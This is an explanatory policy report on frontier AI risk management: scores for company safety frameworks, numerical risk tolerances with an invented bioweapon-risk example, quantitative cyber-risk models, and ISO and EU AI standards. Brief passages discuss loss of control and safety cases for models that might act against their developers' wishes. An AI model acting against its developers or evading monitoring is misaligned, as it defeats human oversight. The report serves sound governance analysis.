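| **Overall** | **18%** | **Anthropic, 34%** | **54%** |

The Canadian developer Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%. The last column uses the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall, which is three times the median but still far short of what Campos and colleagues recommend.

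The combined score is useful because a company can't easily call a commitment impossible when a competitor has already made it. But some commitments are easier for some companies to make than for others. A company whose models are not very dangerous gives up little by promising strict controls on dangerous models. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers.

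Governance has the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk, and only G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had a dedicated risk committee of managers. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit, though OpenAI scored 90% on board oversight. Outside review was more common than internal audit but often narrow. Anthropic, for example, committed to a roughly annual review of whether it had followed its procedures, but the review would not examine whether those procedures kept people safe. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

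The companies did even worse on looking for unknown risks. Nine scored zero and the others at most 10%. In its first framework, OpenAI committed to a permanent effort to find new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", but its later framework contains no such commitment.

### How much the scores show

SaferAI graded documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, even though its framework committed it to sharing test results. A cautious company that publishes little would score low despite good practice. Companies also earn credit for having a commitment, whatever its quality, so a threshold can count in a company's favor even if it is set so high that a dangerous model would not reach it.

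Scoring also requires judgment. Stelling and colleagues had several people review the scores and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780, which makes their work unusually easy to challenge. For example, they write that no company sets a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, such as a refusal rate above 99%. But xAI's limit on answers to dangerous biological and chemical queries amounts to a refusal rate above 95%. The graders may have counted this limit elsewhere or considered it too weak, but another reader could reasonably have given xAI more credit.

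The ranking also depends on the weights. Without the governance scores, OpenAI averages about 33% and Anthropic about 29%, which reverses the top two, and G42 drops from third to fifth. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework.

SaferAI also created the standard it used to score the companies. Campos wrote the 2023 post, led the 2025 proposal and co-wrote the assessment, so the low scores do not independently confirm his criticism. The scores are better evidence of which commitments each company has made than of how dangerous the company is.

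Other assessors have reached different rankings by looking at more than frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index with 33 indicators in six areas. Stelling and colleagues report that both the index and the scorecard AI Lab Watch rate Google DeepMind above Meta, with AI Lab Watch giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead, at 21%, because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind gets more credit when assessors also count its safety research and model cards. The broader assessments are probably better for an investor comparing the two companies' safety work, but SaferAI's is more useful to someone who wants to know which commitments each company could later be accused of breaking.

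SaferAI's scores also describe the frameworks of 2025. Anthropic earned its 34% for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

### Where the standards don't fit

Low scores are less damning if companies are being scored on things that nobody knows how to do. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues describe how established methods work poorly on general-purpose models. They attribute each problem to a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit between frontier AI and established risk management, or poor application of methods that do work. Of the 15 problems they list under planning and identification, they attribute eight to poor fit, six to poor application and one to a lack of consensus.

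The hazard and operability study, a standard way of finding hazards, is a poor fit for general-purpose AI models. Engineers go through a system and apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to what each part should do. In a chemical plant, applying "no" to coolant flow means asking what happens if the flow stops. This works well when the engineers know the purpose and limits of every part. But a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and customers may connect it to tools that its developer has never seen.

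Responsibility is also harder to assign when customers adapt AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that an organisation identify whether it is the producer, provider or customer of an AI system. But Google and Microsoft are both producers and providers, and a hospital that trains a model further on its own records becomes a kind of developer as well as a customer. The hospital and the model's maker may each assume that the other is responsible for testing a feature.

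Past incidents are a poor guide to AI risk. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends learning from reports about similar systems, but many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may reflect publicity more than likelihood or severity. Many AI safeguards are also too new to have a record of real use.

These problems weaken Campos's 2023 advice to start from existing standards, but less than they might seem to. In the same post, he wrote that risk experts from other industries considered the ISO standards extremely weak and that adapting them to general-purpose AI would take a lot of work. The poor fit is a good reason for a developer to be unable to calculate the probability of a catastrophe, but it does not justify having no internal auditor.

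### What companies could fix now

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap exists because companies have not adopted mature practices, while the risk analysis gap may exist because nobody has developed such practices yet. This seems broadly right. Banks have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board risk committees, and a developer could appoint them within months. Letting outside evaluators write their own reports would require only a contract clause. The White House accord covers outside audit and board oversight, so some of the scores should rise.

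The accord's four promises do not include a search for unknown risks, but developers could start one now by adopting the open-ended exploration that Campos and colleagues recommend. They could also decide in advance who will judge whether a newly found risk needs its own tests and safeguards. Meta's framework already covers part of this, since it provides for adding new areas of risk and designing tests for them. No search is guaranteed to find every risk, but without one, developers will discover new dangers mainly by accident.

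Developers can only partly quantify risk today. A developer can measure how often skilled attackers get past a filter and publish the failure rate it will accept, but it cannot yet show with much confidence that this rate keeps the chance of catastrophe below a particular level. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to combine test results with a wider model of risk, and the results can change with slight changes in a prompt's wording.

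Campos argued that a lack of accidents should not stop companies from estimating risk, because the nuclear industry developed probabilistic risk assessment when it had few failures to learn from. That is a good reason for AI developers to publish rough estimates with wide ranges now. But AI developers lack the kind of understanding of their models that nuclear engineers had of the physics of their reactors.

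Loss of control is the area where companies most clearly have to wait for research, because standards committees had no proven method to give them. The median score was 6% for processes meant to show that a model is safe even if it might act against its developer's wishes, and OpenAI scored highest, at 30%. Anthropic said it would develop an "affirmative case" for safety but did not explain how, and Google DeepMind was still researching approaches.

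In 2023 Campos suggested that companies state in their policies that they cannot show their measures are sufficient to manage catastrophic risk. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to acknowledge significant risks, which partly meets this suggestion.

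## Capability thresholds and tolerable levels of risk

Anthropic has promised to acknowledge significant risks, but people disagree about how large a risk must be to count as significant. Most safety frameworks avoid this question by focusing on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger specified safeguards. A risk tolerance is the greatest risk an organisation will accept, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm.

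Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a capability threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Testers can investigate whether a model fits this description, but the threshold does not specify how likely an attack would have to be for the risk to be too great. For models at this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers argue strongly that small groups "will not become significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy uses "significantly" instead of stating a tolerance, and the word is as vague as the "unlikely" that Campos criticised in 2023.

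*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how capable those people are and how well society has prepared. Two models with the same abilities could therefore pose very different risks, for example if one were available only to vetted laboratories and the other to everyone.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

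Aviation has the best-known numerical limit. Koessler and colleagues report that, under American rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so engineers can't test for this rate and have to calculate it from what they know about the aircraft's parts. The limit doesn't rule out such failures, since a fleet with 10,000 aircraft always in the air would reach a billion hours in about 11 years.

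Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear regulators require operators to show that each reactor's annual chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000, and its annual chance of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. A group of 100 reactors exactly at the core damage limit would average one damaged core a century. The limit on releases is stricter because a damaged core does much less harm if the radiation stays inside the building. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter than America's.

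Britain relies less on fixed numbers. Operators must make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and the regulator judges each plant separately. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear guidance still treats a yearly chance of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Someone setting a tolerance also has to decide which accidents it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from rocket launches to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total almost unchanged. If they had split the same dangers into ten categories and allowed 30 in a million for each, they would have tripled the total without raising any single limit.

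AI developers cannot simply copy another industry's risk threshold because these thresholds vary so much. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A developer could at least explain its choice, but Stelling and colleagues gave one AI framework a score of 0% for justifying departures from other industries' norms.

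### A worked example

Suppose a society decides that AI may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills a million people. (All figures here are invented.) Five developers have models that could help an attacker, and the society divides the allowance equally among them. Each developer may then add at most a 1 in 50,000 chance per year.

One of the developers estimates that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year. Each group has a 0.1% chance of success without the developer's model and a 0.5% chance with it. Before safeguards, the model adds 20 × 0.4% = 0.08 successful attacks a year, or one every 12.5 years. This is 4,000 times the developer's allowance, so its safeguards must stop 99.975% of the added risk.

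The developer has little idea how many groups there are, so it repeats the calculation with two.

| | 20 groups | 2 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks added per year, before safeguards | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Attacks the developer may add per year | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Share of added risk that safeguards must stop | 99.975% | 99.75% |
| Share that may get through | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Test attacks needed, with no successes | About 12,000 | About 1,200 |

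Safeguards that stop 99.975% of attacks let through a tenth as much risk as safeguards that stop 99.75%. The last row shows how many independent test attacks would have to fail before the developer could be 95% confident in its safeguards. A large company might manage 1,200 serious attempts by skilled teams, but 12,000 would be much harder. Even then, the result would be useful only if the testers were as determined and inventive as real attackers.

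No terrorist group has ever killed a million people in one attack, but this is only weak evidence that there are two groups rather than 20. With 20 groups, we would expect 0.02 such attacks a year without any AI, or one every 50 years, so there would still be a 37% chance of going 50 years without one. With two groups, that chance would be 90%.

The developer can also work backwards from the tolerance to a capability threshold. If there are 20 groups and the best available safeguards stop 99% of the added risk, the tolerance allows the model to raise each group's chance of success from 0.1% to at most 0.11%. The developer would then set its threshold at the test score it thinks corresponds to this increase. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the worst dangers, so in practice developers mainly have to limit what their models can do.

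Dividing the allowance works only if every developer keeps to its share. Suppose four developers have perfect safeguards and the fifth stops 99% of the added risk. Attackers can go to the fifth developer, whose model then adds 0.0008 attacks a year, eight times the allowance for the whole society.

### Whether to use numbers

A developer that published this calculation would show its guess at the number of groups. A critic who thought the number was 200 could say so, and both sides would know what they disagreed about. Developers can also use numbers to compare dangers. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers who define thresholds only by capability may accidentally accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, because they never measure the two in the same units.

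Numerical limits also make it harder to weaken a rule unnoticed. A limit of 1 in 20,000 is clearly looser than one of 1 in 50,000, but readers can't tell whether changing "significantly" to "substantially" loosens a rule.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably without a record of accidents or a good understanding of how models fail. Attackers also adapt, so a filter that stopped 99.9% of attempts in March could be nearly useless in April if somebody publishes a way around it. Readers may trust a figure like 99.975% more than they should because it looks like an engineering measurement, although in the example it depends on guesses about the number of groups and their chances of success.

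A tolerance also gives the developer a reason to produce low estimates. By assuming two groups instead of 20, it could make the same published limit ten times easier for its safeguards to meet. Publishing a numerical limit therefore exposes weakening only if the developer also publishes its assumptions. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. No single expert would then estimate the total that the developer wants to keep low.

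These are good reasons not to let an estimate alone decide whether a model is safe to release, but weaker reasons not to publish one. A developer that sets a capability threshold in words has also guessed how dangerous a model at that level would be, and critics can't examine the guess unless the developer publishes it. Koessler and colleagues recommend a sensible compromise, in which developers use a risk tolerance to help set their capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the thresholds.

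### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a harsher criticism. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about human extinction from AI, but they speak only for themselves. They reviewed five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all from early 2025 or earlier.

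They argue that a framework protects people only from dangers its writers have foreseen. Tests may miss some of those dangers, and safeguards may fail against the rest. None of the five companies estimated how much risk remained after testing and safeguards, or stated how much it would accept. Each company continued to build more powerful models as if the remaining risk were small, without having shown that it was.

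Collman and colleagues' clearest example is Anthropic's March 2025 policy, which left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not understand the danger well enough. Yet in the same policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no danger it had left untested posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues observe that poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small.

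They want each company to estimate the chance that it will overlook a dangerous ability, that its tests will miss one, and that its safeguards will fail. If a company puts each of these at 5% and treats them as independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 14%. Many such failures would do no serious harm, but a company can't say how many if it has never done the calculation.

The argument is incomplete, because a company may keep going without being confident. It may think the risk is high but expect less careful rivals to cause even more harm if it stops, which was part of Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge to pause. Anthropic now says in its policy that it will explain in its Risk Reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks. But it still has to estimate the risks to compare them with the benefits or with what rivals would do, so most of the criticism still applies.

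It is hard to see how anybody could estimate dangers that nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues accept that the first figures would be guesses that would be improved later. But a company could write 0.1% as easily as 10%, and outsiders would have no good way to check. They would learn what the company believes, which is useful, but not how much danger there is.

### Risk matrices and quantitative models

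Many organisations avoid precise estimates by using a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each square has a rating, such as "medium" or "high". The risk analyst Tony Cox set out the problems with this method in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008).

A risk matrix can put very different risks in the same square. If a square covers events with a 1–5% chance of causing 10,000–100,000 deaths, the expected number of deaths can be anywhere from 100 to 5,000. A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A 4% chance of 90,000 deaths gives 3,600 expected deaths, while a 6% chance of 11,000 deaths gives 660. But if the next likelihood band starts at 5%, the smaller risk gets a higher likelihood score and the same severity score. Cox found that matrices can be worse than choosing at random when the most severe events are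 also the least likely, as one hopes AI catastrophes are.

Some researchers have tried to replace the bands with explicit models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, of attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by highly capable institutions. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general procedure.

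Each risk model calculates an expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To get the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided an attack into steps, such as entering a network and running malicious code, and estimated the chance of completing each step given success at the one before. They first made these estimates for attackers with little or no AI, then asked how the estimates would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. This turned a test score, which is all that most capability thresholds use, into an estimate of harm.

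For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine security experts gave their best guess for each quantity, along with the highest and lowest plausible values. They then discussed their answers and estimated again, a procedure called the Delphi method. Each expert made about 50 estimates per round. Because the nine scenarios together required thousands of estimates, Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, which gave a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

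According to the models, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. Expected losses fell in the other two, but this may be partly an artefact, because the language model often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the extreme losses and so lowered the average.

The estimates were very uncertain. For ransomware, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The experts' average was also higher than at least three quarters of their simulated results, so a few extreme outcomes determined much of it. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was only a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored that figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

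Their work is more useful for showing where the experts disagreed. Their estimates of probabilities were fairly close, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more. In the biological example, too, uncertainty about the number of groups made a tenfold difference. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is worrying because models have improved so much since. OpenAI now classifies GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so the setting with the most capable AI, which is also the most uncertain, is probably the most relevant.

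### Who should set the tolerance

Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to prove that they stay within that limit. AI developers mostly do both themselves. For example, OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates whether its combined protections are "sufficient" at each stage of a model's development.

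Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, and the worked example adds a practical reason to the democratic one. The society's limit applies to all five developers together. If a sixth appears, each share has to fall from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 60,000, and no developer has the authority to impose that on the others. Governments also know more about potential attackers through their intelligence services, while developers know more about how much their models help attackers. A government could therefore set the tolerance and estimate the number of groups, and each developer could show what its model adds and how much its safeguards stop.

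Regulators would still have to choose a number. Koessler and colleagues describe three common methods. The first is to look at risks people already accept, such as driving. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, unlike most victims of an engineered epidemic. The second is to copy a limit from a different industry, but existing limits vary widely, and regulators would have to decide which to copy. The third is to weigh harms against benefits. Maritime regulators did this by using revenue to measure benefit. They calculated airlines' revenue per death and applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than to the company whose model helped make it.

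National regulators would also be deciding for people who can't vote for them. American nuclear rules consider the population within 50 miles of a plant, whereas an AI-assisted attack could happen anywhere. If the United States accepted ten times as much risk as France, as it does for reactor cores, French people would bear some of the extra danger. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments and that countries harmonise the evidence they require. That would help only if the countries also agreed on how much risk to accept.

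On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each limit, and the first limit would focus on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company believes society must decide how far AI should go beyond human intelligence, but it did not say how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have.

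The proposed limits are capability thresholds, which OpenAI wants to base partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Agreeing on a perplexity score would set a level of ability, but not the chance of disaster that society is willing to accept at that level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's internal code.

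## What a consensus standard is and what a certificate shows

Outsiders could compare developers' perplexity scores if every company measured them on the same text in the same way. Standards bodies write measurement rules like this for many industries. Deciding which perplexity scores are dangerous would require a different kind of standard.

| Kind of standard | What it fixes | Existing example | Possible version for frontier AI |
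|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | What words mean | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts | A definition of "loss of control" |
| Test method | How to measure something | ISO/IEC TS 4213, on how well a system sorts items into classes | A procedure for measuring how often attackers get past a filter |
| Management process | What an organisation has to do | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | A duty to search for unknown risks |
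| Performance | The result a product must achieve | EN 1078, which limits how hard a blow may jolt the head inside a cycle helmet | A filter that fails in at most one attack in 1,000 |

A performance standard is the hardest kind to write for frontier AI because the committee needs both a reliable test and an agreed limit. Standards bodies also publish documents that contain no rules. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned guide to Europe's AI standards that contains neither requirements nor guidance, so a company's claim to comply with it would be meaningless.

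### From a proposal to a published standard

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI standards, developed ISO/IEC 42001. An international standard usually begins when a national standards body, such as America's ANSI or Britain's BSI, proposes it. The national bodies on the committee vote on whether to start, and several must promise to supply experts. Those experts write a draft in a working group, and the committee comments on it, often in several rounds. National bodies around the world then have about three months to vote and comment on the draft.

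A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. Suppose 30 participating members and 12 other national bodies vote. If ten of the 30 object and everyone else approves, the draft passes with 24% against, but if one of the 12 also objects, it fails with 26% against. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues, which "need not imply unanimity".

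Each country has one vote, so companies such as Google and OpenAI cannot vote themselves. They can still influence the result through employees who help write the draft or sit on the national committee that decides how a country votes.

ISO lets committees plan for between 18 months and three years to develop a standard. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO reviews published standards every five years, while IEC review periods range from three to 12 years. SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, so its first routine review is due around 2028, though the committee can revise it sooner.

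### Who attends and who pays

ISO does not pay the experts who write its standards. Their employers usually cover their time and travel. A large developer can easily spare an engineer for this, but a small charity may have only one person who understands the subject.

The best-documented AI committee is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards organisations, set up in June 2021. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). ETUC is one of four organisations that the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting. These organisations can send experts to any working group and comment on drafts, but they are only observers on the technical committees (CEN-CENELEC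 slide presentation, 2026).

The European Commission gives the four groups' average yearly funding in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. ETUC gets €366,000 and the consumer group ANEC gets €1.37 million. Together, the four get about €4.2 million, which has to cover standards on every subject, not only AI.

People disagree about how much industry dominates JTC 21. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that in a sample collected by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, only 16% of experts came from academia and 9% from civil society. Both sets of figures could be right if many of the experts in the questionnaire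 were independent consultants, some of whom may have corporate clients. Outsiders can't check this, because even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The Commission defends a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is reasonable, but companies also have an interest in setting requirements they already meet. Rivals can also agree more easily on vague wording, which may be one reason standards often remain abstract, as Ziosi and colleagues find.

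Large companies do not control everything. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But small firms want cheap compliance as much as large ones do. ANEC has experts in every working group, though it has to cover catastrophic risk along with all the other ways AI could harm consumers.

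JTC 21 does not publish its agendas, minutes or membership. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing material used to prepare drafts would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she called these significant issues, given the standards' legal status and possible effect on fundamental rights. In November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The secrecy is a serious weakness for standards on catastrophic risk, because a reader who finds a weak requirement cannot tell whether the experts lacked evidence for a stronger one or a company objected to a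 stronger one.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should run a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it develops or uses AI. The organisation first decides which parts of its business the system covers. Its leaders then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, and assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It must also give staff enough resources, keep records, carry out internal audits and correct failures.

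An annex lists 38 controls, such as testing a system before deployment, monitoring it afterwards and giving staff a way to report concerns. The organisation compares its own safeguards with this list and may leave out a control if it can justify not needing it. It must document these choices, so an auditor can ask about them.

A certification body audits the organisation, first by examining its documents and then by checking whether staff follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Separate accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, check that certifiers are competent and impartial. SC 42 published a standard for this purpose, ISO/IEC 42006, in 2025. An organisation can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited certifier, which no accreditation body has checked.

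Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an accredited certificate from the certifier Schellman. Amazon had announced its own two months earlier, covering four named services, including Textract, which reads scanned documents. A certificate for Textract is little evidence about how Amazon handles a dangerous frontier model, so anyone relying on a certificate needs to check what it covers.

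### A certified developer and a biological weapon

Suppose a developer holds an accredited certificate that covers everything it does. The developer releases a model that helps a man with one year of university biology work out how to grow and spread a dangerous virus, after he had failed to do so without it.

The developer could still have met the standard's requirements in full.

| Requirement | What the developer did |
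|---|---|
| Assess risks and rate their likelihood | Listed biological weapons and rated the likelihood "low" |
| Assess effects on society, including foreseeable misuse | Described an epidemic and estimated the deaths |
| Treat the risks and have management accept what remains | Added a filter, after which a vice president accepted the residual risk in writing |
| Test the system against release criteria | Set a 95% refusal rate as the criterion and measured 96% |
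| Monitor the system and correct failures | Found the man's conversations a week later and improved the filter |

Every row depends on a judgment that the standard leaves to the developer. The developer chose the 95% criterion, defined "low" and decided how much risk the vice president could accept. An auditor would check that the tests took place and that the right person signed the form. Neither the standard nor the certificate requires the auditor to have a virologist repeat the tests.

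The certificate would still have some value. If the developer had never considered biological misuse, an auditor could report a failure to comply, since the standard covers foreseeable misuse. An auditor could also report a failure if the developer measured 90% and released the model anyway, contrary to its own procedure. After the attack, investigators would have a dated record of who accepted the risk and on what evidence. A developer may well be more careful if its executives know that such a record exists.

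The certificate shows only that the developer had an orderly process for deciding how much danger to accept. The European Commission reached a related conclusion when it rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the quality management requirements of the EU's AI Act. It did so because the standard and the Act use fundamentally different concepts of risk and set different objectives for the management system.

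### Harmonised standards in Europe

Since 1985 the EU has often limited its product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write them. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, so regulators start by assuming that it complies with the matching part of the law.

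Article 17 of the AI Act will require a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to have a quality management system. If the company follows the harmonised standard for such systems, it is presumed to comply and does not have to persuade regulators from first principles that its system is good enough. It may ignore the standard, but then it has to prove compliance in some other way. The presumption therefore gives firms a much stronger reason to adopt a standard than ISO can.

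It also gives a private committee considerable influence over what a law means in practice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The Commission acknowledges that it must monitor the work closely and check the results before it cites them. Five officials from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation are registered to follow JTC 21, but they do not write the standards. If a cited standard proves inadequate, member states and the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

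JTC 21 is far behind schedule. The Commission first asked for standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. In *What happened*, Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, says the work is late because the subject is complex, the standards organisations have limited resources, and consensus is slow in one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees. He adds that existing international work did not cover some of the Act's requirements, so experts had to start from scratch.

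In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group would complete the six most delayed drafts. If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

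The first result was EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. This was nearly three and a half years after the Commission's first request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17. A company that follows EN 18286 must still show that its product meets the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management and accuracy. The standard on risk management, which is more relevant to catastrophic risk, was due to enter public enquiry after EN 18286, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

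Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems so that standards could be ready. Most of these rules now apply from December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products from August 2028. The delay may be sensible for companies that need guidance, but it means slow work on standards held up the law.

Even if these standards arrived on time, they would do little about frontier models. The Commission's request covers only the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, a term that refers mainly to uses such as recruitment and policing. The EU has a separate Code of Practice for general-purpose models. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that JTC 21 postponed new work outside its AI Act mandate, so the committee was unlikely to start work on frontier models soon.

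### Work on frontier models

SC 42 has so far concentrated on terms and processes that apply to any kind of AI. In 2025 it published ISO/IEC 42005, guidance on assessing how AI systems affect people and society. It has also begun work on a red-teaming specification, which is closer to what frontier developers need because they currently differ in how they attack their own models and report the results.

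In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, works with developers on tests and guidelines. Until June 2025 it was called the AI Safety Institute, and under that name it drafted guidelines for managing the misuse of powerful models, including for biological weapons and cyberattacks. In early 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents. CAISI's guidelines are voluntary and do not need the consent of dozens of national bodies, so it can change them faster than ISO can change its standards. The US government can also change CAISI's priorities more easily than ISO's.

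China's TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, helped produce an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. The second version, released in September 2025, lists loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as risks. The framework is guidance, but it can shape the standards that TC260 writes later, and Chinese law can make standards mandatory.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that separate efforts like these may duplicate each other or leave companies unsure which rules apply where. A developer that sells its model in all three markets could end up running three versions of the same biology test. But a single international committee would need American and Chinese government experts to agree on some of their most sensitive security concerns, so several partial standards may be the best available for now.

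### Whether certification changes conduct

Research on ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, offers some evidence on whether certified firms behave better. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard requires a management system but doesn't limit how much harm a firm may cause. A certified factory must have an environmental policy and check its own progress, but it can still pollute more than an uncertified one.

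In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after Potoski and Prakash accounted for past emissions and past compliance with the law. They also tried to correct for the possibility that firms already planning to become cleaner were more likely to seek certificates. No statistical correction can fully exclude this, but the result still supports process standards.

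"Covenants with Weak Swords" uses "weak sword" to mean enforcement that relies on outside audits without publishing the findings. ISO/IEC 42001 is enforced the same way, since a customer can see the certificate but has no right to the audit report.

Later research paid more attention to symbolic adoption, in which a firm gets the certificate but barely changes its daily work. Olivier Boiral studied nine certified organisations in Canada for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) and found that much of the activity was ceremonial and meant to satisfy auditors. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that certified facilities that implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental results than certified facilities that implemented it poorly.

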